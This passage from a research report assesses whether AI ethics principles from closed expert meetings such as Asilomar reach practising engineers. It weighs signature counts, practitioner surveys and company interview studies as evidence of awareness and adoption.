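A signature is reasonable evidence that the signatory knew of the principles and agreed with them, which are the first two stages of adoption. Signatories did not have to say what they would do differently, so a signature is not even a self-report of adoption. A citation shows that an author knew of the document, but that author may be a critic. Similar wording in two guidelines can show that their writers read the same things. None of this involves engineers unless someone applies one of the guidelines in a company.

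Signatures can also be a poor measure of who follows a norm. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the meeting, defended voluntary norms to Gizmodo in 2017 by citing the treaty against land mines. He said the United States had not signed it but followed it anyway because of the political consequences of breaking such a strong norm. If Lin was right, a count of the treaty's signatories would have missed a country that complied. A count of Asilomar signatories would also include any researcher who signed and changed nothing.

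A practice that matches a principle may have another origin. IIIM, an Icelandic institute, has an ethics policy that rules out projects with military funding and projects to create AI-controlled weapons. The policy fits Asilomar principle 18, which calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and the institute's director attended the meeting. But the institute was already campaigning on the subject, and it presented the policy as part of that campaign, not as a response to Asilomar.

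The signatories' names could support a better study than the signature totals could. A researcher could compare signatories' published work or their companies' products before and after 2017 with those of similar people who did not sign. Signatories probably cared more about safety to begin with, so the study would have to compare how much each group changed, not only how the groups differed. It would also mainly cover researchers, because their work is public.

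### The dispute over Asilomar's influence

Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar process restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. They also argue that it was an agenda-setting manoeuvre to promote longtermism, a movement that gives high priority to protecting people in the distant future.

The evidence for the first charge is mixed. Blue and Hogan say the meeting focused on threats to human existence and diverted attention from harms that automated systems were already causing, such as surveillance and racial discrimination. In the timetable Conn published, all of Saturday's main sessions are on human-level AI and superintelligence, which supports the charge. But much of Friday went to jobs and the economy and Sunday to law, policy and ethics, and only five of the 23 principles come under longer-term issues.

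Blue and Hogan's complaint about public engagement is sound, since nobody who wasn't invited could change the agenda or the text. They weaken it slightly by naming Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics of AI, because Conn lists her as present. Kate Crawford, whose work on the environmental damage from AI they cite, spoke on a panel about law. The other five critics they name, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are not on Conn's list.

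The evidence of industry control is mixed. The sponsors included Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and many guests worked for large technology companies. But four of the seven members of the scientific organising committee were university professors with no company post listed. The other three worked for Microsoft, Google and IBM, and the IBM member, Francesca Rossi, was on leave from a professorship at the University of Padua. Blue and Hogan also cite Google's firing of two AI ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, as proof that well-meant principles fail to change companies. (Google says Gebru resigned.) The case shows how little protection such researchers had, but it is weak evidence about the Asilomar text in particular.

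Defenders reply that experts who agree early can supply the content of later rules. Lin argued for establishing norms while the field was young, instead of leaving research to a market driven mostly by efficiency and profit. On this view, it matters little that the principles were vague and voluntary if people with more power later turned them into firmer rules.

Both critics and defenders assume that the Asilomar meeting shaped later frameworks, but they disagree about whether that was good. What Blue and Hogan call setting the agenda is very close to what the Institute calls being formative. The evidence for this influence is largely that the later frameworks came after the meeting and resemble its principles. Even if the meeting did influence the people who write frameworks, an engineer may be as unaware of the later documents as of the Asilomar principles.

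### Later expert statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety leave less of a record than Asilomar. The participants sign their own statements, so the signatures mainly show that they agreed with one another. In these statements, they mostly ask governments and leading developers to act, so any success would show up first in treaties and company policies, and only later, if at all, in the work of someone like Ines.

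Selected experts also produced the Singapore Consensus of 2025, though they built on the International AI Safety Report, a public review of the evidence backed by more than 30 governments. The lead authors of the Consensus included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had all attended Asilomar. The text sets priorities for safety research, so uptake would most naturally appear in research grants and papers. The clearest sequel is the 2026 edition with its ten principles for AI agents, which shows that the expert community kept working on the subject, but not that practitioners took up the results.

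The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 drew on a much wider range of people, but the process was no more open. Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that participants wrote its 33 principles in several in-person workshops and completed them after a gathering in New Orleans to ratify the text. Tina Nguyen of The Verge reported that even the guests in New Orleans did not know who else was coming. The coalition included trade unions, churches and campaign groups from the left and right, and Whittaker was among the early endorsers. This variety partly answers Blue and Hogan's complaint about who attends, but not their complaint about invitations.

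At launch the declaration had a little over 100 individual endorsers. The Future of Life Institute later counted 908 people and 313 organisations. The organisations may matter more than the people, since a union, for example, can inform its members and sometimes bargain with an employer. These figures don't show how many signatories build AI systems.

A larger signature total is not better evidence about practice. The Future of Life Institute reports 5,720 signatures for the Asilomar AI Principles, 31,810 for its 2023 pause letter and 106,385 for a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The two later texts each make a single demand that anyone can support, whether or not they work on AI. The Asilomar AI Principles contain more that applies to engineers' work.

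*AI Principles* reports that in the poll on the declaration, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 69% supported the declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence. The poll took place on 19 and 20 February, about two weeks before the declaration came out, so its publication cannot explain the answers. Likewise, if 83% of engineers in a survey agreed with an Asilomar principle, they might simply have already held that view. The survey would have to ask separately whether they had heard of the Asilomar principles.

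## Surveys of what AI practitioners know and where they learned it

There appears to be no published figure for how many practitioners have heard of the Asilomar AI Principles or any other text from a closed expert meeting. Survey researchers have mostly asked how familiar practitioners are with topics such as privacy, fairness or AI ethics in general, and occasionally with laws and official guidance. Their results cover only comparable norms, but they give a rough idea of where practitioners learn norms and how widely a document can become known when a government backs it.

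A practitioner can be familiar with a topic without knowing about a particular norm. If Ines, the engineer at the travel insurer, said in a survey that she was very familiar with accountability, her answer would not show whether the norms set at Dumfries House had reached her.

### Familiarity with topics

Between October 2022 and February 2023, Pant, Hoda and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work on AI systems (*Ethics in the Age of AI*, 2023). Thirteen percent called themselves very familiar with the concept of ethics in AI development, 41% reasonably familiar and 33% somewhat familiar. One person was not familiar with it at all.

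Pant and colleagues showed 100 respondents Australia's eight official AI ethics principles and asked which ones they were aware of. They report that the majority knew of privacy, but give the figure as 18.03%. Respondents could tick several principles, and the published percentages add up to exactly 100, so they are shares of all ticks rather than of respondents. With 100 respondents, the only total that fits every percentage is 355 ticks. Privacy received 18.03% of those, which means 64 of the 100 respondents ticked it.

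Of the 100 respondents, 64 ticked privacy and 12 ticked a separate option, "All". Some may have ticked both, so between 64 and 76 knew of privacy as a principle. By the same calculation, 43 to 55 knew of fairness and 42 to 54 of transparency. Only 12 to 24 knew of contestability, the principle that people should be able to challenge what an AI system does.

Even these counts are probably too high, because each principle came with a short definition, and respondents could recognise a sensible idea without ever having met it as a principle. Just before the list, an attention check required respondents to select fairness as the most discussed principle. A later check named Australia's list, but no question covered whether respondents had heard of it before taking the survey.

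*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a larger survey, run in August and September 2024, with 414 respondents from 43 countries. Among the 307 who had developed AI, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, 89.3% with transparency and explainability, and 88.0% with accountability. Democracy and the rule of law was the least familiar of the nine principles surveyed, at 75.7%.

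The two surveys don't show that awareness rose after 2023. Baldwin and colleagues counted anyone who was "somewhat familiar", and by that generous measure 87% of Pant's respondents were already familiar with AI ethics as a concept.

The other 107 respondents had never developed AI, yet 81.2% of them were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, and 74.8% with respect for human rights. Most educated adults would probably say they are familiar with these topics, so high familiarity with them is poor evidence that any particular norm has reached the profession.

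Surveys of machine learning researchers have the same limitation. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in 2019, 3% were hearing of AI safety for the first time and 15% were very familiar with it, meaning they had worked on it. The question defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which many researchers would regard as ordinary good work.

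In the same survey, conducted in 2019, 68% of respondents thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it did, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Zhang and colleagues warn that the increase may be due to a change they made to the definition of AI safety. The Asilomar meeting took place between the two surveys and could easily get credit for the increase, but they don't connect either figure to knowledge of the meeting.

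Some research described as measuring awareness measures opinions instead. *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development* (Eryilmaz, 2026) set out to compare awareness of AI ethics across 11 countries. It surveyed 127 people, reached in November 2024 with help from European professional societies. The questionnaire asked whether they agreed with statements such as "AI serves the interests of humanity and human welfare". 67% agreed with that one, but someone can hold that view without knowing anything about AI ethics. The sample is also weak evidence about practitioners, since more than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24 and only 36.6% worked in technology. The survey missed an opportunity, because members of professional societies would be an excellent group to ask about a particular code or declaration.

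Two older surveys add little. IEEE Computer Society's *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022) reports that a survey of 211 software companies, first published in 2020, found some awareness of the need for AI ethics standards, but not enough. A company's answer doesn't show how many of its engineers would give the same one. Baldwin and colleagues also cite a survey in which 99 practitioners and lawmakers named a lack of ethical knowledge as one of the main obstacles to applying AI principles. The respondents were judging the field, so their answers don't show which documents they knew themselves.

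### Familiarity with documents

Baldwin and colleagues come closest to measuring awareness of documents. They asked about eight governance initiatives, including the EU AI Act, the US executive order on safe AI, and the technical AI standards and AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. About 58% to 62% of respondents with AI development experience were at least somewhat familiar with each initiative. On a scale from 1 to 5, average familiarity was about 2.9 for the initiatives and 3.9 for the principles.

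Engineers would probably know less about voluntary principles from a closed meeting than about a law that can lead to fines, because companies have more reason to tell them about the law.

The figures for the initiatives are also strangely similar, with only about four percentage points between the best-known and the least-known. A law that made headlines around the world ought to be much better known than a set of technical standards. Many respondents may have rated their general confidence about AI regulation and given every document roughly the same score. Still, the answers reflect some real knowledge, because Europeans were the most familiar with the EU AI Act and North Americans with the other seven initiatives.

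Managers were the most familiar with every initiative, while quality assurance and security staff were the least familiar. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict this, since managers handle the policies that a company shows to outsiders. The difference could also arise simply because reading policies is part of a manager's job. The survey didn't measure whether the work of the less familiar staff followed the documents, so its results fit either explanation.

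Respondents at companies with more than 100 employees knew the initiatives less well than those at medium-sized companies. Familiarity with principles followed a similar pattern, and Baldwin and colleagues suggest this may be because large companies leave such matters to policy teams. If so, an engineer at a large company could follow a norm every day through an internal checklist without knowing where it came from, and low awareness among engineers would be compatible with high adoption.

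### Familiarity with specialist terms

Technical terms are a better test than broad topics, because someone who knows one has probably come across the research behind it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about four terms from AI safety research:

- **The AI alignment problem** is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. 47% knew it well or fairly well.
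- **Scalable oversight** means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. 23% knew it well or fairly well.
- **Instrumental convergence** is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. 21% knew it well or fairly well.
- **Coherent extrapolated volition** is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. 8% knew it well or fairly well.

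Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had *heard* of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Field describes the gap in knowledge as striking, but many of the experts were also unfamiliar with some machine learning terms. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields. Both terms come from machine learning courses. Researchers specialise, and a safety term may be no more obscure to them than a statistical term from another branch of their field.

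Agreeing with concerns about AI risk doesn't seem to require much of this knowledge. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who didn't know the vocabulary. Field found that people who knew the terms tended to be more worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The causation could easily be reversed, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings at random, which barely changed their opinions. A few pages are a weak treatment, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need an explanation.

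Few of these experts were practitioners in the sense used here. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field took part in.

### Where practitioners learned about AI ethics

Pant and colleagues also asked what had made respondents aware of ethics in AI. The published percentages are again shares of all ticks, of which this question had 272.

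| Source | Published percentage | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace rules and policies | 23.16% | 63 |
| News and media | 19.85% | 54 |
| Personal interest | 18.01% | 49 |
| Personal experience, such as using software | 17.65% | 48 |
| Professional experience | 14.34% | 39 |
| Customer complaints | 6.25% | 17 |
| Other (university) | 0.74% | 2 |

Workplace rules were therefore a source for nearly two-thirds of respondents, although the published figure suggests less than a quarter. This is the best survey evidence that employers are an important route by which norms reach practitioners. It is also consistent with closed meetings influencing practitioners indirectly, through company policy.

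News coverage was a source for 54 people, only nine fewer. Rogers expected the news to spread awareness and adoption to come through respected colleagues. Pant et al. did not offer colleagues as an answer, so their survey can't test the part about adoption.

The list also left out universities. People rarely write in an answer when there are boxes to tick, so Pant and colleagues are mistaken to conclude, from the two people who wrote "university" in the space for other answers, that universities had made few respondents aware of AI ethics. In answer to another question, 66% said their formal education or training had prepared them at least moderately well to put ethics into practice. Professional societies and expert meetings were also missing from the list, so the fact that nobody wrote them in is very weak evidence that nobody learned from them.

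Baldwin and colleagues asked 22 AI researchers where they looked for guidance on ethics, and gave them a more useful list of options. Fourteen chose their own institution's guidelines and policies, 13 their own judgement and experience, and 11 the academic literature. Judging by the percentages for each region, seven chose AI ethics workshops and conferences, five of them in North America. This is the closest these surveys come to evidence that practitioners learn norms from meetings. But the sample was very small and consisted of researchers, and most academic workshops are open to anyone who registers.

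### Does knowing the EU AI Act teach people the principles?

Baldwin and colleagues report that familiarity with the EU AI Act was the strongest predictor of familiarity with AI ethics principles. The statistics don't show that people learned the principles from the Act. Evidence that they did would support Haas's theory that experts reach practitioners through officials and law.

They used LASSO regression, which starts with many possible predictors and drops those that add little. It kept nine of 141. With the other eight held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity with the Act was associated with an increase of 0.154 points in average familiarity with the principles, on a scale from 1 to 5. The article also reports this increase as 15.39%, but it is a fraction of a point, not a percentage.

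The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.074 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.30. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the method had already searched for the predictors that fitted best. A positive view of regulation was almost as strong a predictor, at 0.152, with a smaller standard error. Another of the nine predictors was average familiarity with all the initiatives, including the Act itself, so the model can't cleanly separate the Act from the other initiatives.

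A simpler model with a larger sample, 267 respondents, gives firmer evidence of a correlation. Each extra point of average familiarity with the initiatives was associated with 0.419 extra points of familiarity with the principles. This could happen in several ways without one causing the other. Suppose 50 engineers take a company course that covers both the Act and the principles, and afterwards rate their familiarity with each at 5. Another 50 don't take it and rate both at 3. Familiarity with the Act would then predict familiarity with the principles perfectly, although nobody learned the principles from the Act.

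The causation could also be reversed, if people who care about fairness go on to read the law. Or some respondents may be more confident and rate themselves highly on every question. Baldwin and colleagues write at one point that knowledge of governance initiatives "drives ethical practice", but they measured practice by how often respondents said they considered ethics, so confident respondents could produce that result too. Random assignment would be a much better test of whether the Act teaches the principles.

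### Are European practitioners more aware or less?

Baldwin and colleagues found that Europeans were less familiar than others with every principle except data protection and privacy, where they matched North Americans. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and reported consistently higher awareness among Europeans. Baldwin's result is more surprising, because the EU has done more than most governments to regulate AI.

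The regional difference is also statistically fragile. Its p-value was 0.0102, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Baldwin and colleagues ran 16 tests, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance, so they lowered the threshold to 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The difference did not meet it. LASSO also dropped location as a predictor of familiarity with the principles.

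The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. Deng and colleagues count practitioners as aware if they recognise that responsible AI exists and matters to their organisation, and the European studies they cite often trace this awareness to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Such awareness is mostly about privacy, the one principle on which the Europeans in Baldwin's study did as well as the North Americans. A programmer in Berlin could know the GDPR thoroughly and still be unsure about "non-discrimination and freedom of privileges", another principle on Baldwin's list.

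People may also judge themselves by different standards. An engineer whose company has spent months preparing for the AI Act has seen how much there is to know about transparency and might choose "somewhat familiar", while one who has only read a blog post might choose "very familiar". This explanation seems plausible, but self-ratings can't confirm it. A short factual test would confirm it if Europeans scored higher while rating themselves lower.

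Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were interviews, and few asked Europeans and Americans the same questions. Their conclusion is therefore also weak evidence of a difference, and ranking the regions on either basis would be unwise.

### How far to trust the answers

Pant and colleagues recruited 83 of their 100 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Baldwin and colleagues recruited 276 of their 414 there. Paid panels are a reasonable way to find software workers, but the fee gives people a reason to claim experience they don't have. Prolific didn't let Baldwin and colleagues select people by job, so they filtered by industry, programming knowledge and regular use of AI tools, and relied on respondents to describe their own roles.

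Baldwin and colleagues also advertised on forums such as Reddit and Kaggle, offering a raffle for gift cards, but this was not obviously better than paying participants. They received 200 complete responses and kept 138 after removing suspicious ones, including copied answers and text that looked AI-written. People who spend time on AI forums have probably also seen more debate about AI than an analyst who maintains a bank's credit model.

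Pant's sample was very junior. About 71% had two years or less of experience in developing AI, and more than half were 30 or younger. In one of Baldwin's models, people with over ten years of experience rated their familiarity with the principles about half a point higher than people with one or two years, so a more senior sample might have scored somewhat better. But the junior sample is also a strength for this report, because junior practitioners are the least likely to be invited to closed meetings.

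The most serious problem is that admitting ignorance of ethics is embarrassing, and few engineers want to tell a researcher, even anonymously, that they have no idea what fairness means. Baldwin and colleagues left the word "ethics" out of their recruitment notices, which should have reduced the number of people who joined because they already cared about it. But participants could still describe themselves too favorably once they saw the questions.

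The same applies to reported adoption. About 68% of Baldwin's respondents with AI development experience said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work. One AI researcher said of the ethics statements in academic papers, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences". It is unknown how many of the 68% would say something similar if they felt as free to.

Most of these biases would push the figures up, so the figures are best read as upper limits, and the low ones are more informative than the high ones. If people exaggerate what they know and about 40% of AI developers still don't claim even some familiarity with the EU AI Act, a large minority probably know very little about it.

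### A question that would measure awareness

A survey could measure awareness of a closed meeting's norms with four short questions, shown one at a time so that later ones can't influence earlier answers:

1. "Please name any principles, codes, laws or public statements about AI that you had heard of before today."
2. "Before today, had you heard of any of these documents?" The list, in random order, would include the Asilomar AI Principles, the EU AI Act, the respondent's national professional code, and an invented text called the Harrogate Principles on AI. The answers would be "no", "not sure", "yes, but I have not read it" and "yes, and I have read at least part of it".
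3. For anyone who says yes to Asilomar: "Which of these do the Asilomar AI Principles call for?" The correct answer would be avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The wrong ones would be a six-month pause in training large models, a licence for AI engineers, and a ban on superintelligence.
4. "Where did you first hear of it?" The answers would include an employer, a colleague, a university course, a professional society, the news, someone who attended the meeting, and "I don't remember".

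Asking about an invented document lets researchers correct for exaggeration. Suppose 40% of respondents say they have heard of the Asilomar AI Principles, and 30% say they have heard of the Harrogate Principles, which don't exist. Let *a* be the share who have really heard of Asilomar. If all of them say so, and everyone else falsely claims to have heard of it at the same 30% rate, then *a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) = 0.40, and *a* is about 14%. The correction is rough, because a real name may attract more false claims than an invented one, but 14% is likely to be much closer to the truth than 40%.

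The third question isn't enough on its own, since a quarter of people who choose at random will get it right. It also tests more than awareness, because a person can know that a document exists without remembering its contents. It is most useful for checking the answers of people who say they have read the document.

The sample matters as much as the wording. If true awareness is around 5%, a survey of 100 people would find about five, but could find two or nine by chance. With 400 people, the margin of error falls to about two percentage points. A random sample from the staff lists of several ordinary employers, such as banks, hospitals and retailers, would be better than one from AI forums. The Dumfries House Principles are still new, so a researcher who acted quickly could ask about them within weeks of publication and again a year later, to see whether awareness lasted after the news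 coverage ended.

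## Interviews and case studies inside companies

Surveys suggest that many practitioners hear about AI ethics from their employers. Interviews and case studies can show what employers then do with a norm and at what point they drop it. No interview study appears to have followed a norm from a closed expert meeting into a company. The existing studies cover companies' own principles, guidance from public bodies and professional associations, and AI ethics in general, so they are evidence about comparable norms.

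### Early company cases

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. The companies ranged from software firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six interviewees agreed that it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but all answered no when asked whether their AI development practices did so.

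Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that the academic debate had not reached industry at large, and that published guidelines, such as those from IEEE and Google, gave developers too little help in acting on them. Their evidence about the guidelines is indirect because the interviews focused on practical matters, such as documentation and unexpected errors, rather than on particular guidelines. The answers therefore don't show whether these developers had read the guidelines and found them useless or had never seen them. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) add in *AI Ethics in Industry* that IEEE itself had suggested that practitioners had not widely adopted its guidelines.

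These companies were more careful than the six answers of "no" suggest. They did some of what the guidelines recommend, apparently without taking it from the guidelines. Three of the five documented who had decided what during development, and a fourth had introduced a new management process for the same purpose. One company had also removed functions from its system to make it more predictable. The interviewees mostly explained such steps by the needs of customers, projects or the company, and sometimes by professionalism. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently.

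Vakkuri and colleagues also conclude that regulation makes developers deal with ethical issues and raises their awareness of them. Their interview with a developer of medical software supports only the first claim. That developer's team followed strict rules and thought about ethics "even less because we already have such clear regulations". If this is typical, the practitioners who comply most reliably may be among the least aware of the principles behind their work.

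The 2019 framework paper also summarises interviews with eight people at three healthcare AI companies. Developers there regarded transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. They felt accountable for programming errors and knew how to handle them, but could only speculate about wider effects on society. Programmers have had decades to develop routines for handling errors, but nobody had given these developers similar routines for social harm.

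### What changed after 2022

These cases are small and old. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review of 161 studies is much broader. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and several others, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed research from 2019 to August 2025 that involved people working on AI in industry. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review mostly summarizes reported adoption.

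In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, meaning whether its results differ systematically between groups of people, and many had not heard of the software toolkits for doing so. Those who tested usually did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards describe in-house testing procedures, internal audits, staff with titles such as AI ethics specialist, and toolkits that companies have adapted to their own products. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

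Outside documents also begin to appear in the later studies. Practitioners had built NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into their companies' processes, and some said a Google guidebook had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is good evidence that a text written elsewhere can reach practitioners' daily work. But both texts are practical guides from large organisations, and most closed meetings produce shorter, vaguer texts.

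Some of the apparent progress may come from a change in whom researchers interview. Once companies had hired fairness specialists, researchers could interview them, and one of the later studies did. Twenty specialists can describe a well-established testing process even if the other 980 engineers at their company never test anything. Deng and colleagues also cite a study by Vaast that avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners perceived a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is better evidence of a real change, but the change is in how important people think ethics is rather than in what they do.

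The complaints have changed much less than the job titles. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Judging by the review's yearly totals, only 54 of the papers appeared before 2023. Even if all 54 report this, at least 67 of the 107 later papers must do so too. More than 100 papers also report that principles, tools and guidelines are too abstract for the work.

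Developers can use a tool without following the norm behind it. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex, although other data, such as occupation, can partly reveal it. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they had picked. A researcher who counted toolkit use would record both groups as having adopted the norm.

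Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the toolkits whose growing use they report. All nine had also published research that met the review's inclusion criteria. Both facts call for some caution about the positive findings, though the reviewers don't play down the barriers.

### From a principle to an engineer's task

A principle changes Ines's work at the travel insurer only if her employer turns it into a task. That usually takes several steps, and a company can stop after any of them. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from interviews held between December 2019 and July 2020 with 49 people who worked with AI at 24 financial organisations in 11 countries. The table shows their answers beside an invented example of each step at Ines's company.

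| Step | At Ines's insurer | At the financial organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The board decides that humans stay accountable for high-stakes decisions | All had AI principles, because the researcher chose organisations that did; two-thirds ran training on them |
| Named owner | The head of claims becomes responsible for the policy | About three-quarters of interviewees named a committee or group, and a quarter named one person |
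| Review step | No agent goes live until the head of claims has checked how it handles large refusals | Just under half described a formal procedure, and another quarter were writing one or hoped to |
| Tool | Ines builds a screen on which an employee approves each refusal above £5,000 | Just over half mentioned checklists or similar technical guidance, in use or in development |
| Performance target | Ines's annual appraisal counts refusals that nobody reviewed | Three people, at three organisations, said that theirs measured whether staff followed the principles |

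The last step is by far the weakest. None of the 49 people knew of a reward for following the AI principles. But Ines's team has a target for claims settled per hour, so an approval step that slows her down makes the target harder to meet every day, and she faces no penalty for leaving it out.

The researcher grouped the answers into eleven components that might help a company put AI principles into effect. Seven were familiar from research on ordinary business codes: communication, management support, training, an ethics officer or committee, a way to report problems, enforcement and measurement. The other four were new: technical guidance, adequate technical infrastructure, a suitable organisational structure, and a mix of disciplines.

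Many failures may come from a lack of basic infrastructure, such as a complete list of AI projects. Only about a quarter of the organisations seemed to have one. Reviewers can't review a model they don't know exists, even if the board sincerely supports the policy. Employees found the list easier to compile in organisations with a central AI team than in those where data scientists worked in scattered groups.

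Reporting was another weak point. Nearly everyone would have used the whistleblower line for a deliberate breach of the principles, but people knew of no formal way to report an accidental one. The unreviewed refusals at Ines's company are an accidental breach, since nobody has lied or meant any harm. An employee who noticed them might reasonably feel that a whistleblower line was the wrong place to raise them.

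About a third of the interviewees doubted that everyone working with AI needed to see the principles. One manager preferred to let data scientists explore freely and decide afterwards what was safe to release. Other interviewees thought that leaving practitioners out of the drafting had made adoption harder. Their view gives the argument from participation some support, but it is only opinion, since nobody compared principles that staff had helped write with those written without them.

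The eleven components are a useful list of places to look for problems, but they are untested. The researcher labelled a component important if more than half of the interviewees discussed it. Most people discussed training, for example, but that doesn't show that trained staff behave any differently. The sample probably also makes the industry look better than it is, because the researcher began with people who led AI ethics work, who then suggested colleagues, and because it included banks, which are used to regulation. Few of even these organisations measured whether staff followed the principles, so a typical retailer in 2020 was unlikely to be doing better.

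### Ethics staff without authority

Naming an owner achieves little if the owner has no authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Interviewees described the product teams they worked with as largely agreeable, but problems arose when advice threatened to delay a launch, because product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers rarely backed the ethics staff against them.

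One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Consultation was evidently optional, so the people with the most to learn from it could skip it if they thought they didn't need it, which a compulsory review would not have allowed.

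Willing engineers could get stuck too. When an ethics worker recommended toolkits that show how well a model performs for different groups, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" There was often no clear answer and no legal standard. Unlike the director, these engineers were ready to act, but nobody with authority had turned the principle into a number, and no engineer wants to choose the company's definition of fairness alone.

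The need for quantitative evidence also worked against ethics staff. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature unrestricted would lose more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there, so the default was to keep pursuing engagement. He also had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations like these break up the personal relationships that ethics staff rely on when they have no formal power.

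AI ethics work put some people at personal risk. One interviewee had started this work at a previous employer, and left because he expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would become the whistleblower and have no protection. Others pointed out that people from marginalised groups often carry more of this risk.

Ethics staff succeeded in some cases, so their jobs were not purely for show. They found allies, joined projects early, and presented fairness problems as product defects. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" almost entirely and offered to help teams make something better. An engineer persuaded this way would probably say in a survey that the team had improved quality, and the researcher would miss that the team had adopted a norm.

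*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief on the same interviews, states that many companies have published AI principles but relatively few have made meaningful changes. That may well be true, but 25 interviews can't establish how common the problem is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Several of the 25 might have described the same company. The interviews do establish how a norm can fail even where nobody openly opposes it, because a few well-described cases are enough to show that.

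The brief suggests that regulation could give senior managers a reason to act and protect the staff who raise problems. The studies Deng and colleagues reviewed partly support this. Practitioners often get resources by warning of legal risk, and even the expectation of a law can lead a company to appoint staff and write policies. Visible demand from customers also helps. But Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork to satisfy a regulator without changing its decisions. They cite Lauren Edelman's work on American anti-discrimination law, under which courts came to treat such procedures as evidence of good faith.

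An employer also has no power over other companies, and many AI products now combine models, data and services from several firms. A contractor who connects a chatbot to a hospital's booking system can't inspect how another company trained the underlying model, and a firm that wants to check its model for bias may need data that a customer holds. Staff at start-ups may recognise the value of checking for bias, but few start-ups can spare anyone to do it.

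### Can practitioners influence their companies?

Practitioners can also influence their company if it can't easily replace them. Ahmed and Jia (2024) argue in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* that AI scientists are scarce and tend to favour responsible AI, so companies publish principles partly to attract them.

Ahmed and Jia used patents and job adverts to identify 8,734 companies that worked on AI, then searched the web for their AI principles. They found principles for only 125 companies, or 1.4%. A one-unit increase in their measure of how often a company advertised AI jobs requiring a PhD was associated with 22% higher odds of having published principles. For a company with a 5% chance of having principles, that would mean a chance of about 6%.

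It is hard to say how much extra hiring one unit represents. Ahmed and Jia describe the measure as a logarithm of the number of adverts, averaged over three years, but its highest value is 17.1, which as a natural logarithm would mean about 27 million adverts for AI scientists at a single company. They may have added the three years together instead of averaging them. The regressions also use only 496 observations, apparently because many companies don't publish their research spending, so the comparison covers far fewer companies than the search did.

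Some of the other results fit the theory. A company's AI patents did not predict whether it had principles, which suggests that working with the technology is not enough. Companies whose researchers wrote more papers with universities, where most research on responsible AI takes place, had 28% higher odds of having principles. Those that hired more scientists from departments active in such research had 19% higher odds, but that result is weaker (p = 0.083).

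These findings don't show that the scientists caused the principles. As Ahmed and Jia acknowledge, a company that does a lot of research might recognise the risks of AI without pressure from its staff. It might also be more famous and more worried about its reputation. Ahmed and Jia did adjust for size, revenue and research spending, and they report that a company's volume of AI research stopped mattering once they took its demand for deep learning specialists into account. A stronger test would be to follow the same companies over time and check whether principles appeared soon after a sudden shortage of scientists and not before it.

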